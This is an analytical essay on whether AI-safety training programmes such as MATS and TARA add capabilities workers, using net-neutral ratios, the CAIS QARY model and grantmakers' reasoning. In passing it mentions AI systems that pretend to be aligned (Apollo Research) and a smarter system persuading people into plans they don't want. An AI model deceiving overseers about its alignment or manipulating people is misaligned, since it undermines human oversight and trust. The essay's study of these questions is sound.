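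If few people learn about OpenAI from 80,000 Hours' job board, the board also supplies it with few engineers, and most of the harm would come from the implied endorsement. 80,000 Hours agreed to change the wording of its disclaimers. The board has since increased its focus on AI and, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), no longer lists mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. AI jobs will presumably make up a larger share of its listings, so its choice of AI employers matters more than before.

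An unknown engineer on a pretraining team adds very little to a company's reputation. If a training programme displays the company's logo to show where its alumni work, that may improve the company's reputation more than any one of those alumni does.

### What staff did when it mattered

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned and replaced the board. This shows that staff can have great power when they act together, though here they used it to overturn a decision by the board that was supposed to hold the company to its mission.

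It doesn't show that safety-minded staff had been corrupted, or that they were typical of those who supported Altman. We don't know how many alumni of training programmes worked at OpenAI at the time or what they did. Some employees may have been protecting their shares, and others may have distrusted the board's explanation. According to 80,000 Hours, Altman seemed willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where OpenAI's mission would no longer have bound them. A safety-minded employee could therefore have supported his return as the less dangerous outcome.

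In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team resigned, complaining of a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its computing power to their work, but they reportedly never got access to it. OpenAI then dissolved the team. If senior safety researchers couldn't get the company to keep a public promise, a junior capabilities engineer has little hope of doing so. Still, people resign when persuasion has failed, and we hear much less about when it works. The departures also became part of the public case against OpenAI. After an earlier wave of departures in 2021, seven former employees founded Anthropic, which some consider the best thing safety-minded staff have done and others see as the start of another competitor.

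In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic has attracted more safety-minded people than perhaps any other frontier company, so this is fairly good evidence that employing them doesn't guarantee that a company will hold to commitments that could put it behind its competitors. It is weaker evidence about their influence, because they may have argued against the change and lost, or may equally have supported it because they thought a pause would only let less careful companies get ahead. Three months before the change, Carlsmith had written that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race, and that he wished he were more confident it would.

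The best evidence for the optimists is the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), in which 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and the chief scientist of Meta's AI work. So concern about the speed of AI is no longer confined to safety teams.

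But signing the letter committed employees to little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly supports it and points out that it calls for preparations, not for anyone to slow down now. He thinks this careful wording let people sign without agreeing about the danger. One signatory, from Google, thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. Signing was also fairly safe for employees whose own leaders had signed, and Gold reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea. The letter came about a week after OpenAI disclosed the hacking incident, and the incident may have persuaded more people than any colleague did.

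### Separating influence from selection

None of these events shows whether safety-minded capabilities staff act differently from their colleagues. The letter could help answer this because its list of signatories is public. A programme could match each of its alumni in capabilities jobs with a colleague who does similar work at the same company and joined at about the same time, then compare how many in each group signed.

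In an invented example, 30% of the alumni signed and 10% of their colleagues did. The difference of 20 percentage points might reflect the kind of person who applies to a safety programme. To check, the programme could look at applicants it narrowly rejected who now have similar jobs. If 26% of them signed, selection would account for 16 of the 20 points and the programme for about four.

MATS would struggle to do this alone. If 10% of its 446 alumni before 2026 work on capabilities, that is about 45 people, and a difference of four percentage points among them would be fewer than two people. Several programmes would have to pool their records. They should also look at actions that demand more of a person than a signature, such as refusing a project, reporting a problem, moving to a safety team or resigning.

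Evidence that alumni behave differently would not show that they influence their colleagues, since a worried engineer can sign every open letter without changing anyone's mind. Measuring influence would require looking at the colleagues themselves. For example, a company could compare teams that hired an alumnus with similar teams that hired someone else, and see which later ran more safety tests or postponed more releases. Only the companies have those records. A programme could get weaker evidence by asking alumni to name one decision that went differently because of them, and then asking a colleague who was there whether they agree.

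Finding out whether the job changes people would be easier. A programme could ask applicants how worried they are about AI, then ask again three years later. MATS already has similar data for summer 2026, when it recorded how applicants ranked different AI risks. If alumni who took capabilities jobs were less worried from the start, their views would have led them to the jobs. If they started out as worried as the others and became much less so, the companies would probably have changed them, though the programme would still need to ask whether they had learned something true.

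## Weighing capabilities jobs against safety jobs

A programme that adds some capabilities workers can still be well worth funding if its other alumni do enough good in safety. People in the field compare the two with a net-neutral ratio, the number of added capabilities workers whose harm would cancel the benefit of one added safety worker. A ratio of 1:10 means that ten capabilities workers cancel one safety worker. The higher the second number, the less a funder needs to worry about capabilities jobs.

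Nobody has measured this ratio. The values people quote are guesses, and two of them come from MATS, which benefits if funders believe them. But a simple model shows what someone would have to believe to arrive at each value.

### From 1:10 to 1:100

In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, Kidd (2023) responded to critics who thought AI safety programmes were trying to expand the field too quickly. One complaint was that the programmes encourage talented people who end up furthering capabilities. Kidd answered that one additional median MATS fellow working on safety is worth five to ten additional median capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation" and safety has more easy discoveries left to make. He thought it very unlikely that a MATS cohort produced even one to five capabilities researchers. At his ratio,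 five would cancel the work of at most one safety researcher, and MATS had 63 fellows the following winter.

He also doubted that MATS would be responsible for those five. The median fellow was a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject, and only 10% were undergraduates, so he believed most would have ended up in AI anyway. MATS also tried to deter people who mainly wanted money by paying less than a company internship. Kidd writes in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that MATS cut its stipend from $50 an hour to $40 before the summer 2023 cohort, and then to $30 after finding that 85% of alumni would accept that. He thinks willingness to give up salary is one of the better signs that someone cares about the cause. MATS has since reversed part of the cut, as the January 2027 stipend works out at about $37 an hour for a 40-hour week.

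By 2026 the estimated ratio had changed a lot. In an online discussion of field-building, someone writing on behalf of MATS put it at "probably closer to 1:100", though they thought 1:10 "isn't crazy". The comment begins "I now think", which suggests that Kidd was revising his own estimate, but it gives no reason for the change.

Industry growth could explain much of it. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, frontier AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year since an influential 2022 memo warned the safety field against growing too fast. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of capabilities researchers grew 2.5-fold a year for three years while the number of safety researchers grew 1.25-fold a year. The number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher would then have grown eightfold. If the net-neutral ratio rises in proportion, Kidd's five to ten would become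 40–80.

### Why the sizes of the two fields matter

Another commenter in the same discussion defended MATS with a hypothetical example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10:1. If MATS then sent 500 people into each field, which the commenter considered a very pessimistic split, the ratio would become 10,500 to 1,500, or 7:1. The commenter thought this was much better.

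The example doesn't explain why the ratio matters. It may matter because the danger depends on how much safety research people finish before AI passes some dangerous threshold. S safety workers with T years left can do S × T worker-years of research. Capabilities workers shorten T. If there are C of them, T is proportional to C^(−e), where e is again the percentage gain in the speed of progress from 1% more research labour.

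One more safety worker increases the total amount of safety research by a fraction 1/S. One more capabilities worker reduces it by a fraction e/C. So the number of capabilities workers who cancel one safety worker is:

C / (e × S)

The commenter's figures of 10,000 and 1,000 give 10 if e = 1, about 33 if e = 0.3, and 100 if e = 0.1. Two people who quote 1:10 and 1:100 may agree about everything except how much extra staff speed up AI. The size of the fields matters just as much. Someone in a different discussion put the overall ratio of capabilities to safety researchers at 20:1, which would double all three results.

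Comparing 10:1 with 7:1 is exactly right when e = 1, because the amount of safety research is then proportional to S/C. In the example, safety research grows by 43%, compared with 50% if nobody had gone into capabilities. With e = 0.1, it grows by just over 49%. Since e is probably well below 1, the commenter was too hard on MATS, at least within this model.

An obvious flaw in the model is that it treats 1,000 people working for a year as equivalent to one person working for 1,000 years. Kidd made the same simplification when he estimated how large the safety field should be. He supposed that aligning AI would take as much work as the Apollo programme, which he put at 90,000 engineers and scientists for nine years. He also assumed that AI would multiply each safety researcher's output by 30 and that the researchers would have about three years. Those assumptions imply a field of 9,000 people.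 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, liked the spirit of the calculation but found it "a bit too wacky" to be informative. Another reader, Garrett Baker, recalled the programmers' saying that nine pregnant women can't make a baby in one month. Some research has to wait for other research, and hiring more people doesn't shorten the wait.

If 1% more safety staff is worth only half as much as 1% more time, the net-neutral number halves, from 10 to 5 or from 100 to 50. This matters for the choice between 1:10 and 1:100, because duplicated effort is also one of the reasons to think e is low. If it were the only reason, and it affected safety research equally, the two effects would cancel and the number would return to 10. To defend 1:100 with these workforces, someone has to think that something, most likely a shortage of chips, holds back capabilities research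 much more than safety research.

### Other uses for the time

People could use more time for policy as well as safety research. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that the sooner AI matches human abilities, the less time governments have to put policies in place, and that things could be even wilder if this happens during a change of US government.

To include this, let W be the number of safety workers whose research would be worth as much as everything else done with the same time. If W = 1,000, a year for passing laws and preparing institutions is worth as much as a year of research by 1,000 safety workers. The net-neutral number becomes C / (e × (S + W)). The table keeps the commenter's workforce sizes and uses invented values of W.

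| Value of time for other purposes, in safety workers | Net-neutral number if e = 1 | Net-neutral number if e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 50 |
| 9,000 | 1 | 10 |

People who want speed limits on AI, as Tallinn does, should use a high W, since those limits would take years to negotiate. Someone who expects governments to waste the time should use a W close to zero, and someone who thinks earlier AI would save many lives through medicine might use a negative W. Kidd's own concern about policy counts against the 1:100 ratio. With W = 1,000, he would need e to be about 0.05 to reach that ratio.

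The workforces will also change in size. If AI arrives a month early, safety researchers lose the last month before the threshold. If there are 5,000 of them by then, that month would have contained five times as much research as a month does now, so the harm from an extra capabilities worker is five times as large. Growth in the capabilities workforce has the opposite effect, because it means an extra worker today brings AI forward by less. When e = 1, the net-neutral number after both effects is the ratio of capabilities to safety workers just before the threshold.

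AI systems may be doing much of the work by then. Kidd describes the field's main plan as building an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system just good enough to speed up alignment research more than capabilities research. If the plan succeeds, the last few months will contain an enormous amount of safety research, and a capabilities hire who takes some of that time away from the field will do much more harm than one would estimate from today's headcounts. If AI instead speeds up capabilities research more, the net-neutral number rises. That rise would not be a good sign, since it would only mean that so much labour was going into capabilities that one more person made little difference.

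### How much room for error a programme has

In MATS's career data, the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs among alumni was 8:1. At a net-neutral ratio of 1:10, a programme breaks even with one safety worker for every ten capabilities workers, so MATS's ratio is 80 times the threshold. For every nine of these alumni, the programme gains eight safety workers and loses the equivalent of a tenth of one. At a net-neutral ratio of 1:100, MATS's ratio is 800 times the threshold.

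That margin shrinks when we account for which capabilities jobs alumni take. Kidd's estimate was about the median capabilities researcher, who in 2023 might have been working on image generation. But two of the three alumni who described their capabilities jobs in MATS's survey mentioned pretraining at Anthropic. If C includes only people who directly push the frontier forward, the group Mowshowitz had in mind, it might be 1,000 instead of 10,000. The net-neutral number then falls from 10 to 1 when e = 1. If alumni are also twice as productive as the average person in that group, it falls to 0.5, and MATS would clear the threshold by only a factor of four.

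The 8:1 ratio also counts all the jobs alumni hold, including any they would have taken without MATS. If MATS was responsible for only one in eight of the safety jobs but all the capabilities jobs, it would have added one safety worker for each capabilities worker. That is still ten times better than the break-even ratio of 1:10, but at the pessimistic value of 0.5 the programme would do more harm than good. So a critic who accepts the basic model has to be pessimistic about several things at once, and would do better to challenge the assumption that safety jobs make AI safer.

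### Safety jobs that achieve little

Many people who worry about AI doubt that the average safety job achieves much. In a discussion of whether field-building is still worthwhile, one commenter said that most current alignment work is useless, like most work in any field, and that one more technical researcher is unlikely to make a big difference. The commenter thought most of the benefit comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and from building tools that help countries or companies coordinate.

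This is less damaging to the net-neutral ratio than it sounds. If 90% of safety research is useless, a new safety worker adds only a tenth as much, but the field also loses only a tenth as much when it has less time. These effects cancel only if the time has no value beyond safety research, and this commenter's interest in coordination implies that it has some. In that case, with e = 1 and W = 1,000, the net-neutral number would fall from 5 to about 0.9, which MATS would clear by a factor of about seven.

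New safety workers might also be less useful than existing ones. Another commenter guessed that perhaps half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Someone replied that newcomers can use the same systems to learn faster. The commenter still thought the argument held for research, but agreed that it applies much less to policy and communications. The argument also applies to people who go into capabilities, and if half of them never catch up either, the ratio stays the same.

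Safety research can have capabilities externalities too. One researcher argued that confident false statements are a major obstacle to commercial uses of AI, so work on honesty is valuable to companies. The researcher also thought that work showing what models are doing inside probably has similar effects. If a safety worker speeds up AI as much as a full-time capabilities worker does, then at a 1:10 ratio of capabilities harm to safety benefit, the safety job still keeps 90% of its value. The same reasoning appears in an older online argument that safety researchers make up a small part of the capabilities workforce but a large part of the safety workforce, so their effect on safety usually matters more.

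The comparison fails if safety research speeds up AI much more than ordinary capabilities work does. Oliver made roughly this complaint about RLHF. If one safety worker offsets ten capabilities workers, the safety worker would do net harm only by contributing more to capabilities than those ten people combined. That could be true of a few projects but can hardly be true of the average one.

A harsher critic defined a genuine safety role as one in which any qualified person would increase safety faster than capabilities, and put the chance that OpenAI has such a role at about zero. A funder could apply this view to every frontier company and count all their safety staff as capabilities workers. If 10% of MATS alumni work on capabilities, 17% on safety at AI companies and 63% on safety elsewhere, the totals become 27% in capabilities and 63% in safety, or 2.3 safety workers for every capabilities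 worker. That is still 23 times the threshold of one safety worker for every ten capabilities workers.

### Solving today's problems but not tomorrow's

A more serious objection is that safety work may succeed on current models and fail on later ones. One commenter distinguished "locally robust" alignment, which works for systems like today's, from "asymptotically robust" alignment, which would keep working for systems far more capable than people. Progress on the first kind lets companies deploy more powerful models. If companies always deploy models slightly more powerful than their methods can handle, each improvement in those methods increases the danger. The commenter no longer believed the most extreme version of this, that such work mostly backfires, but knew people who did.

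The commenter thought MATS put most of its effort into local problems, which are already hard, and too little into the question of what we should ask a vastly smarter system to do. This focus might be right, because there will be no later problems to solve if nobody survives the next few years. But a moderately smarter system could persuade people to adopt a plan they don't really want, and good results on earlier models might not protect against that.

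Recent experience doesn't settle the matter. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) presents the intuition that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to keep up with the higher stakes. An optimist can point to the improvement, while a pessimist can answer that companies used it to justify raising the stakes.

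At MATS's ratio, 45 alumni would include 40 in safety jobs and five in capabilities jobs. Suppose only one in five of the safety alumni, or eight people, does research that will still help with later systems, and the other 32 each speed up deployment as much as a capabilities worker would. Then 37 people are speeding up deployment, or about 4.6 for each useful safety worker. If the net-neutral ratio is 1:10, the programme still does more good than harm, but its margin falls from 80-fold to about twofold. If counting the value of extra time for lawmaking lowers the net-neutral number to 4, the programme does more harm than good.

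These numbers are invented, and it seems unlikely that most safety research helps the industry as much as work designed to help it. But assuming that it does reduces the margin far more than any plausible error in the count of capabilities jobs would. A funder who takes this assumption seriously should look mainly at what the 40 alumni in safety are researching.

Some people who worry about extreme suffering think a system that nearly shares human values but gets something important wrong could be worse than one that doesn't share them at all. On this view, some alignment research could be harmful even if it doesn't speed up AI development. A net-neutral ratio is of no use to someone who thinks safety jobs and capabilities jobs both count against the programme.

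### Founders and the origins of the AI companies

The comparison so far counts each person as one job. But a single founder can have more effect than hundreds of ordinary employees, and a ratio that compares median workers leaves founders out.

In the 2026 discussion, one commenter argued that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of efforts to get people working on extreme risks. The commenter wasn't sure whether those companies should count, but thought that if they do, field-building has probably done strong net harm so far. A related argument concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI. He was discussing superintelligent AI at length in 2008, when few people took it seriously, and his unusually large audience included many people with the talent to build such AI.

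Asya Bergal, who works on field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, was not persuaded, arguing that anyone who blames field-building for the companies should also credit it with the wider movement concerned about catastrophic risks. She doubted that without field-building AI would have arrived late enough to give society much more time to prepare, and thought the world would have faced the same dangers with less awareness of them. She also expects field-building to have much less effect, if any, on the speed of AI in future, because so much money and interest now come from people with no connection to the movement.

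Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, also wanted people to count costs and benefits equally broadly. The benefits he named were a long public record of taking the problem seriously for altruistic reasons, and a community that people turn to when they want to understand AI. He thought these might outweigh the harm from accelerating AI, but he also considered it "pretty plausible", though not obvious, that field-building had done strong net harm.

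Bergal and Habryka are right that the accounting has to be consistent, but consistency doesn't show which side is larger. Their argument also works better for the past than for a decision about the next grant, because the movement already exists and another cohort of fellows will add only a little to it. Bergal's point about future acceleration is stronger, because an extra founder matters less when investors are already investing heavily in AI.

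We can estimate how much a founder would have to speed up AI to cancel a programme's safety benefit. Suppose a programme adds 80 safety workers to a field of 1,000, along with ten capabilities workers. With e = 1, the amount of safety research done in time rises by about 8%. A single alumnus who founds a company could cancel that gain by shortening the remaining time by about 7%. Early in 2026 Kidd gave 2033 as his central estimate for AI that matches human abilities, which left about seven years, and 7% of that is roughly six months. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Even on his highest figure, one alumnus would have to bring it forward by more than six times as much as ChatGPT did.

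If one alumnus in 90 did that, the programme would have no net benefit. If one in 9,000 did, it would lose about 1% of its benefit. The early movement was small and, according to the commenter, helped start three frontier companies, so its rate may have been uncomfortably close to one in 90. The rate for MATS and similar programmes is probably much lower today. Founding a frontier company now takes billions of dollars, although starting a supplier of training environments takes far less.

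Founders can also do far more good than the median alumnus. Marius Hobbhahn paused his doctorate and joined MATS in early 2023. He concluded that AI systems that only pretend to be aligned were the biggest problem and that nobody was testing for them, so he started Apollo Research to do it. Kidd's 2023 post lists Apollo among three teams or organisations founded by MATS alumni, all of which could hire more researchers. Hobbhahn counts as one safety worker in the 8:1 ratio. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that funders have discouraged people like him by sometimes deliberately limiting the growth of new organisations, though it accepts that this can be right in particular cases.

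Habryka thought that some kinds of field-building are predictably very good and others predictably very bad. The best short test he could offer was to look at the incentives people will face where a programme sends them. He was suspicious if they would be rewarded for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and more positive if they would be rewarded for helping others understand the situation accurately. By this test, a fellowship whose graduates mostly want jobs at frontier companies looks worse than one that trains people to explain AI to the public, even if both have a ratio of 8:1. The test seems especially useful for founders, because someone who starts a company will face its incentives for years.

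### The Center for AI Safety's model

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, has published a more detailed way to value training programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures their benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is research on making models resist inputs designed to fool them.

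The model adds up each participant's research over the next 60 years:

QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

| Factor | What it measures | Values in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist-equivalence | Value of an hour's work compared with a research scientist's | 10 for a professor, 0.1 for an engineer or doctoral student |
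| Ability | Research ability compared with the average in machine learning | About 0.9 to 1.1 for undergraduates and school pupils on the programmes |
| Labour | Share of a full-time research year | 1 for full-time work |
| Relevance | Value of the topic for safety compared with adversarial robustness | 10 for trojans (hidden behaviour planted in a model), 0 for topics of limited relevance |
| Productivity | Output compared with the person's peak | Changes over a career |
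| Time discount | Value of later research compared with research now | Falls by 20% a year |
| Chance of staying in AI | Probability that the person hasn't left the profession | Changes over a career |

The benefit is the difference between the QARYs participants produce with the programme and those they would have produced without it. CAIS divides this by the cost in millions of dollars.

Its simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working from year 2 to year 60, with no time discount. With the programme, they study adversarial robustness, so each produces an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Without it, they work on something irrelevant and produce none. The programme therefore adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

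The same method gives very different results as CAIS adds more realistic assumptions. For a $50,000 scheme that paid stipends to undergraduates doing safety research, the estimate starts at 28 QARYs. It rises to 130 after adjusting for students' chances of reaching different research jobs, and to 900 after adjusting for their ability and the topics they study. Allowing for productivity, people leaving AI and the time discount then cuts it to 17, or 340 QARYs per million dollars, compared with 170 per million for paying a very able scientist to study trojans for a year. CAIS calls its inputs first-pass guesses, and the last step alone cuts the estimate more than fiftyfold, so the results are too uncertain to trust to the nearest hundred.

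The model covers only benefits to technical safety research, and work of limited relevance to safety counts as zero. A graduate who joins a pretraining team therefore scores no worse than one who studies something harmless. A funder who considers capabilities work harmful should give it a negative relevance instead. At a net-neutral ratio of 1:10, a year of capabilities work counts as −0.1 if a year of the safety work in question counts as 1.

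In the example of the ten undergraduates, if one in nine of those who become scientists goes into capabilities, as at MATS, the expected 11.6 years of research split into 10.3 years of safety work and 1.3 of capabilities work. If each year of capabilities work counts as zero, the benefit is 10.3 QARYs. If it counts as −0.1, the benefit is 10.2. Almost all of the fall from 11.6 comes from losing the safety research that those who go into capabilities would have done.

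The assumption about what participants would have done otherwise matters more. In the example, they would have worked on topics irrelevant to safety. If those topics were all capabilities research, they would have produced −1.16 QARYs without the programme. The programme would have prevented most of that loss, so its benefit would go back up to 11.3.

But the size of the penalty depends on which safety work the ratio refers to. If the typical safety worker studies trojans or something equally relevant, a year of that person's work counts as 10, and at 1:10 a year of capabilities work counts as −1. The stipend scheme's benefit then looks much easier to cancel out. With a 20% discount, even an endless career that starts today is worth only five years of work now, so 17 ÷ 5, or three to four, added careers in capabilities research would cancel the scheme's 17 QARYs. It would take somewhat more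 in practice, because undergraduates need years to become scientists. At 1:100 it would take at least 34 added careers, and CAIS's early figures imply that the scheme paid for only about 24 students.

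## How the judgment enters grant decisions

Few grantmakers have publicly explained a grant with anything as precise as a net-neutral ratio. They have mostly written about capabilities jobs in a sentence or two of a comment or payout report. The clearest example is about a $14,901 grant.

### A Saturday course in Australia

In November 2024, Kidd paid for the first cohort of the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) from his Manifund regranting budget. Its founder, Yanni Kyriacos, wanted to teach ARENA's curriculum to 25 people on Saturdays, because few Australians with a job could spend a month at ARENA in London. He aimed to get more than half of them into AI safety roles within 12 months, and hoped that some would staff the AI safety institute that Australia seemed likely to set up. He required applicants to have strong Python skills, some deep learning and mathematics, and 10–15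 free hours a week, but listed no requirement about their motives.

In explaining the grant, Kidd wrote that any programme that trains machine-learning engineers raises "some concern" that its alumni will work on capabilities. He therefore thought it important to select applicants for "value alignment" as well as technical skill, presumably meaning that they share the programme's aims. He funded the whole project. It was cheap, at $459–596 per participant depending on whether Kyriacos found free rooms, and Kidd believed he knew the Australian talent pool better than other funders did.

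He didn't reduce the grant to allow for alumni who might go into capabilities work, although he sometimes pays for only the part of a project he likes. For a conference on AI, animals and digital minds, he estimated that about a quarter of the sessions dealt with AI sentience, the part he wanted to support, and gave $1,500 towards the $5,500 cost. A funder can't divide a training course this way, because nobody knows in advance which participants will take capabilities jobs.

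Kidd's condition didn't specify how TARA should judge applicants' values, or what would happen if it didn't try. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are* describes how the organisers chose 21 people from 46 applicants, mainly on their written applications and without interviews. It mentions no check on motives. In future the organisers would consider coding tests and interviews, to assess coding ability and commitment. They also took a deposit of A$150 from each participant and returned A$165 to those who finished. The deposit is a sensible test of whether people will attend the Saturday sessions, but it doesn't show how they will use the skills. For its 2026 round, TARA asked for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, which is closer to what Kidd had in mind.

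Nineteen of the 21 finished the course. *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* reports that nine of the 15 graduates TARA tracked had won a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. That is 60% of those it tracked but 47% of all 19, and it includes fellowships, so TARA can't yet show that it met its target for safety roles. Its published results don't cover capabilities jobs. Most of the other ten graduates probably stayed in the jobs they already had, since TARA designed the course for people who couldn't leave them. But Kidd had named a specific risk, and checking whether it had happened among 19 people would have taken an afternoon.

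### Whether to fund training at all

Coefficient Giving makes the same judgment on a much larger scale. Its capacity-building team has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025. MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours are among its biggest grantees. In 2026 Bergal, who works on the team, published a long case for this kind of funding. She began by arguing that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on catastrophic risks has roughly doubled their own lifetime impact.

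Her main evidence that programmes can do this comes from a 2023 survey of people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The team asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting answers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came up most often, at 25%.

The survey is good evidence that such programmes change careers, but it can't show how often they change them for the worse. The team chose respondents who were doing, or were likely to do, useful work, so someone inspired by a university group to join a pretraining team would probably not have received the survey. People who think field-building has supplied the AI companies with talent would also expect it to influence careers strongly.

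Bergal added an appendix on how field-building can do harm. Programmes may misrepresent important ideas to the public, put off people who would otherwise be sympathetic, or give power to individuals who make the field worse. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and donor later convicted of fraud. Her best guess is that the good has substantially outweighed the harm, though she says she has heard counterarguments that she doesn't cover.

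Her list does not include capabilities jobs. She discussed acceleration only in the comments, where she said she expected most programmes to add far more to the talent working on catastrophic risks than to the speed of AI development. She called the likely ratio "extremely favorable" but gave no figure. Her judgment seems reasonable for a typical programme. It is hard to check, but a team that gives away $150 million a year could afford to do so.

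One donor came to the opposite conclusion about another funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. In a 2023 discussion of the fund, this person said they would have sent $300,000–400,000 that day if they hadn't been worried that AI safety was a front for advancing capabilities. The fund had given MATS a similar sum, $316,000, the year before. This is the clearest published case of someone withholding money on these grounds, but it involved a donor to a fund, not a grantmaker judging a particular programme.

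One of the fund's managers replied without trying to change the donor's mind. The manager doubted anyone can be more than 60–70% confident that an action will be good for the long-term future, and said the fund could most obviously do harm by advancing capabilities more than safety. If a donor cared most about avoiding that outcome and had good judgment and good opportunities, the manager thought they could avoid it better than the fund could, and admitted that the fund had not kept good track of grants that did harm.

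The manager compared grantmaking to flipping a slightly biased coin many times. If each grant is a little more likely to help than to hurt, a large number of grants should do good overall. But this works much less well if the grants tend to go wrong together. Suppose each of n grants has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The total has:

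mean = 0.2n, variance = 0.96n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 100 independent grants, the chance that the total is positive is about 98%, using a normal approximation. If the correlation between grant outcomes, ρ, is only 0.1, the chance falls to about 73%, and even thousands of grants would raise it only to 74%. The outcomes of grants to training programmes are probably somewhat correlated, because a funder who underestimates the harm of capabilities jobs will do so for every programme. The calculation leaves out the manager's other worry, that one terrible grant could cancel all the good ones.

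A worried funder could therefore put some money into projects that would become more valuable if funding training turned out to be a mistake. Kidd's donations on Manifund include several training projects as well as $5,000 for PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. He doesn't describe this as a hedge, but it could work as one, because a campaign for a pause becomes more valuable if extra talent does speed up AI dangerously.

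### Reasons that funders leave out

Other funders say less about capabilities when they explain their grants. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made over 16 months. The only downside it gives for the MATS grant is that fellows have fewer natural routes into a managed job than interns at an organisation do. When Open Philanthropy gave ARENA £817,200 in 2025, it said only that the grant was meant to prepare people to contribute directly to alignment in technical roles. It didn't discuss people who might use the training for something else.

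Applicants have little reason to mention alumni who do capabilities work. In its 2024 appeal, MATS listed the main ways its programme could fail, including poor selection, inexperienced mentors, a shortage of jobs and fellows who defer too much to their mentors, but it didn't list alumni taking capabilities jobs. It named Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund among the funders it approaches. Since Tallinn favours speed limits on AI, his fund has more reason than most to ask about those jobs.

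No funder appears to have published a case of refusing or shrinking a grant to a training programme because its alumni might work on capabilities. Published rejections wouldn't necessarily reveal such a case. The Long-Term Future Fund has described disguised versions of applications it narrowly rejected, explaining that it didn't have enough money for them. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which the fund published later, describes disguised versions of narrow acceptances as well as rejections. But if an evaluator marks an application down slightly for capabilities risk, it may fall just below the funding line, and the fund can then truthfully say it ran out of money.

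Grantmakers may address the problem in private. Another manager of the fund told the reluctant donor that they thought about it a lot and tried fairly hard to counteract it when evaluating grants. But applicants can't respond to a concern they never hear about, and other funders can't learn from it.

### Habryka's test as a funding rule

Bergal encouraged sceptics of field-building to judge individual projects instead of rejecting the whole category. Habryka, who has made grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, already does something like this by assessing the incentives people will face where a programme sends them.

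A funder can apply this test before a programme has any alumni, but needs a list of the jobs participants are likely to take and some idea of what would earn them a promotion there. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, another of the biggest grantees of Bergal's team, passes easily if its journalists advance by reporting accurately. TARA does fairly well if its graduates join a government institute, and worse if they use their new skills to get into a frontier company. A funder has to judge MATS stream by stream, because only some of its mentors work at frontier companies.

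The test can rank programmes differently from a ratio of safety to capabilities jobs. Imagine two programmes with 100 alumni each:

| Alumni's jobs | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier companies | 80 | 0 |
| Explaining AI to officials and the public | 0 | 40 |
| Capabilities work | 5 | 5 |
| Unrelated work | 15 | 55 |

Programme A has 16 safety workers for every capabilities worker and B has eight, so a funder who goes by the ratio would prefer A. A funder who applies Habryka's test would prefer B, because 85 of A's alumni work for companies that make money from more powerful AI. The choice depends on how far a safety team can resist its employer's incentives. OpenAI's treatment of its superalignment team is a reason for pessimism, but a safety team can be useful without winning every argument.

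Bergal and Habryka would probably disagree about some of the field's best-known successes too. Bergal's examples of good careers include those of Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind and Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI. Under a strict version of Habryka's test, a programme that produced many such people would look suspicious.

That seems too harsh as a rule for refusing grants. Nonprofits have bad incentives too, especially if they depend on AI companies for access or contracts. Habryka himself doesn't think one sentence can sort good programmes from bad, and expects some organisations to be exceptions to their category. The test is more useful for deciding which applications need a closer look. If most of a programme's participants want to work at frontier companies, the funder should ask what they hope to do there.

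### Why the size of the grant rarely changes

A funder who trusts a net-neutral ratio could use it to discount a programme's benefit. If a programme adds eight safety workers for every capabilities worker, and n capabilities workers cancel the benefit of one safety worker, the programme loses 1/(8n) of its benefit. The table shows the same percentage of Kidd's $14,901.

| Capabilities workers who cancel one safety worker (n) | Benefit lost | Same share of the TARA grant |
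|---|---|---|
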